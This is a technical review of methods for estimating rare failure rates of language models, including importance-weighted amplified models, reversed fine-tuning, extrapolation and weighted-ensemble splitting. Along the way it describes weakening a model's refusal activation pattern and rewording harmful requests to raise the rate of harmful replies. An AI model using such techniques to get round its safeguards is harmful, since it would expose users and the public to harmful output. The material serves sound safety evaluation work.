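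Suppose that a certain prompt can produce only two failures, one blatant and one subtle, and that the deployed model fails 0.1% of the time. The table shows two amplified models, each of which fails about half the time:

| | Deployed model | Broad amplified model | Its weight | Narrow amplified model | Its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant failure | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 50% | 0.0004 |
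| Subtle failure | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.01% | 8 |

A sample of 1,000 outputs from the broad model contains about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimate is 500 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.1%, which is correct.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this idea to prompts instead of outputs. They built prompts by drawing each token independently from a known distribution, and asked how often a small language model ranked a target token as the most likely continuation. They measured the true probabilities with more than four billion prompts per distribution and found values between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then shifted the distribution towards prompts that favored the target token and weighted each prompt by its original probability divided by its new one.

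This weighting was generally more accurate than their alternative, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates into its tail. But weighting usually returns zero if the search finds no prompt that produces the target. Extrapolation can still give an estimate then, although it depends on the fitted distribution being right. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also use activations. Their method reaches the tail in a series of intermediate steps and needs no importance weights, but it is unbiased only if the fitted distribution matches the real one.

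Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the prompt fixed and changed the model to make failures more likely. For harmful requests, they partly removed the activation pattern that leads the model to refuse. To keep the modified model close to the original, they could mix in some of the original model's probabilities at each token, so that every output the original could produce remained possible. They could also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes the ratio between the two models' probabilities exactly 1 for each remaining token.

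The 2024 study tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 weighted outputs generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. The comparison left out requests with a direct count of zero, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures.

### Failures that the amplified model misses

The narrow model in the table fails as often as the broad one, but it almost never produces the subtle failure, which accounts for 80% of the deployed model's failures. About 90% of 1,000-output samples from the narrow model would contain no subtle failures, and the estimate would then be 500 × 0.0004/1,000 = 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate of 0.1%. Nearly all the remaining samples would contain one subtle failure, whose weight of 8 would raise the estimate to about 0.82%, eight times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, because the estimates average 0.1% over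 many samples, but a developer who draws one sample will almost never get an estimate near 0.1%. If the narrow model could not produce the subtle failure, the estimate would average 0.02% however many samples the developer drew.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. In a sample without the subtle failure, all the failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is at its maximum. The confidence interval is also narrow.

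Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured this effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to write secure code, and amplified its failures by reversing the change that fine-tuning had made. If M is the model before the fine-tuning step and N the model after it, the amplified log-probability of each token is

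log p_α = log p_M + α × (log p_M − log p_N) − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives N, setting it to 0 gives M, and positive values go beyond M towards more failures.

They tried two ways of estimating the real failure rate from the amplified one, weighting and extrapolation. Extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with α, and it takes the slope from the token probabilities of the sampled failures. In one case, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12.1%) failed at α = 4.5. If the slope there meant that each unit of α multiplied the failure rate by 5, the rate at α = −1 would be 12.1%/5^5.5, or about 0.0017%.

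When the task was to complete a single expression, the failures took one form and weighting worked well. Weighted estimates of 29 failure rates were typically off by a factor of 1.19 to 1.35, depending on how Reichherzer and colleagues chose the amount of amplification. Whole functions can fail in several ways. For these, the researchers calculated coverage, the share of failures in a large direct count whose code also appeared among the amplified failures. The table gives six of their 12 results as the estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect. The training step identifies the model version, and the pilot was a small labeled sample for choosing the amount of amplification.

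| Task and training step | Direct count | Coverage | Weighting | Weighting after a pilot | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, step 10 | 0.012% | 0% | 0.013 | 0.016 | 1.31 |
| File loading, step 8 | 0.010% | 0% | 11 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| File loading, step 9 | 0.008% | 12% | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| Login tokens, step 6 | 0.11% | 61% | 4.56 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| Encryption, step 7 | 0.39% | 90% | 1.32 | 1.55 | 5.03 |
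| Text patterns, step 8 | 2.9% | 99% | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.16 |

In the first row, the weighted estimate is 77 times too low, with a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.020 times the direct count. In the second row, the estimate is 11 times too high because a rare failure appeared once with a very large weight. The direct count in that row is based on only five failures, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Amplification can miss the failures a model still makes. In the file-loading task, fine-tuning had taught the model to load files with a safe function. Reversing the fine-tuning brought back the unsafe function, so the amplified model mostly failed in a way that fine-tuning had removed. But every failure in the direct counts at steps 8 and 9 used the safe function and failed the test because the code didn't catch an error.

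More amplification can make coverage worse. In a separate test on short expressions, Reichherzer and colleagues raised α by 3 beyond their chosen point. The median error was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. Its sample was missing a single output that had accounted for 99.1% of the estimate at a slightly lower α.

Extrapolation depends less on coverage, because it follows the trend in the overall failure rate instead of adding up individual failures. Over both sets of tasks, 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. It can still be far off, as with the estimates of 0.12 and 5.03 in the table. The sampled outputs show how the failure rate changes near the chosen α, but not whether the trend stays linear between there and the real model.

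Weights become more extreme as outputs get longer. If the deployed model is 5% more likely than the amplified one to choose each of 200 tokens, the output's weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. The mixing that Angell and colleagues use keeps every output possible, but weights can still be extreme. With 10% of the deployed model mixed in at each token, a weight can reach 10 per token, or 10^20 for 20 tokens.

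Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the amplified model to fail and hold it closer to the original whenever the effective sample size falls. They warn that training can otherwise concentrate on a few failures that are easy to find. A low effective sample size reveals uneven weights among the sampled failures, but the measure can stay high when the sample is missing an entire kind of failure.

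### Splitting promising outputs instead of amplifying

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) always draw tokens from the deployed model instead of the amplified model, but spend more effort on partial outputs that seem likely to become failures. Suppose the developer starts 1,000 outputs, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses after 20 tokens. Ten look risky and 990 don't, so the groups have total weights of 0.01 and 0.99. The developer then redraws 500 outputs from each group and divides the group's weight equally among them. Each risky output now has a weight of 0.00002 and each of the others has 0.00198. If 50 of the risky outputs end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. In practice, the developer repeats the grouping and redrawing several times before the outputs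 are complete.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the developer forms the groups, because redrawing preserves each group's total weight and the deployed model writes every continuation. Poorly chosen groups only make the estimate noisier. With random groups, about 91% of runs on one prompt produced no failures, so the estimate was zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model that rarely wrote toxic stories. On one prompt, the direct count gave a rate of 0.00124%. With the best grouping, the average of 40 runs differed from that rate by 1%, while the averages for two methods based on amplification differed by 10.5% and 34.7%. The runs varied so much that the close match must be partly luck, and the averages don't clearly show which method is more accurate.

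The splitting method's advantage was clearer when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity after sampling, which raised the directly counted rate on another prompt from 0.0044% to 0.0289%. Estimates that reused the amplified models' samples were 58% and 61% too low, because those models had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. The splitting method, with groups based partly on the model's activations, came within about 2% of the direct count. A developer who later decides to count subtler failures could therefore reuse the splitting method's samples.

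On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model, the method of Angell and colleagues gave a failure rate of 2.1% for hate and harassment, and splitting gave 3.2%. The direct count was 3.8%. For illegal goods, their method gave 0.57% and splitting gave 0.31%, compared with a direct count of 0.25%. Each figure is an average of only five runs.

### From one prompt to a deployment rate

Methods that sample from an amplified model or split outputs all estimate the failure rate for one prompt or a fixed set of prompts. Even a precise rate for one provoking prompt is a poor guide to how often the model will fail in deployment, because small changes in wording can change the rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful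 reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst of 25 rewrites.

To estimate the deployment rate, the developer also has to weight the prompts. If P(x) is how common a prompt is in deployment and Q(x) is how common it is in the test, each failure gets the weight

[P(x) / Q(x)] × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

If prompts of some kind are 50 times as common in the test as in deployment, their prompt weight is 1/50, or 0.02. A failure on one of these prompts with an output weight of 0.002 then has a full weight of 0.02 × 0.002, or 0.00004. Wu and Hilton could calculate the prompt weight because they had defined the distribution of prompts themselves. For prompts drawn from server logs by risk score, evaluators can calculate it from the sampling probabilities, but hand-written prompts have no sampling probabilities.

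Angell and colleagues suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts and estimating failure rates over them, but leave this to future work. Williams and colleagues propose that future versions of deployment simulation sample more heavily where misbehavior is likely, then correct for the bias. This would make it possible to estimate risks too rare to measure with a uniform sample. They add that the method would still miss any failures that a new model's abilities create but old conversations don't bring out.
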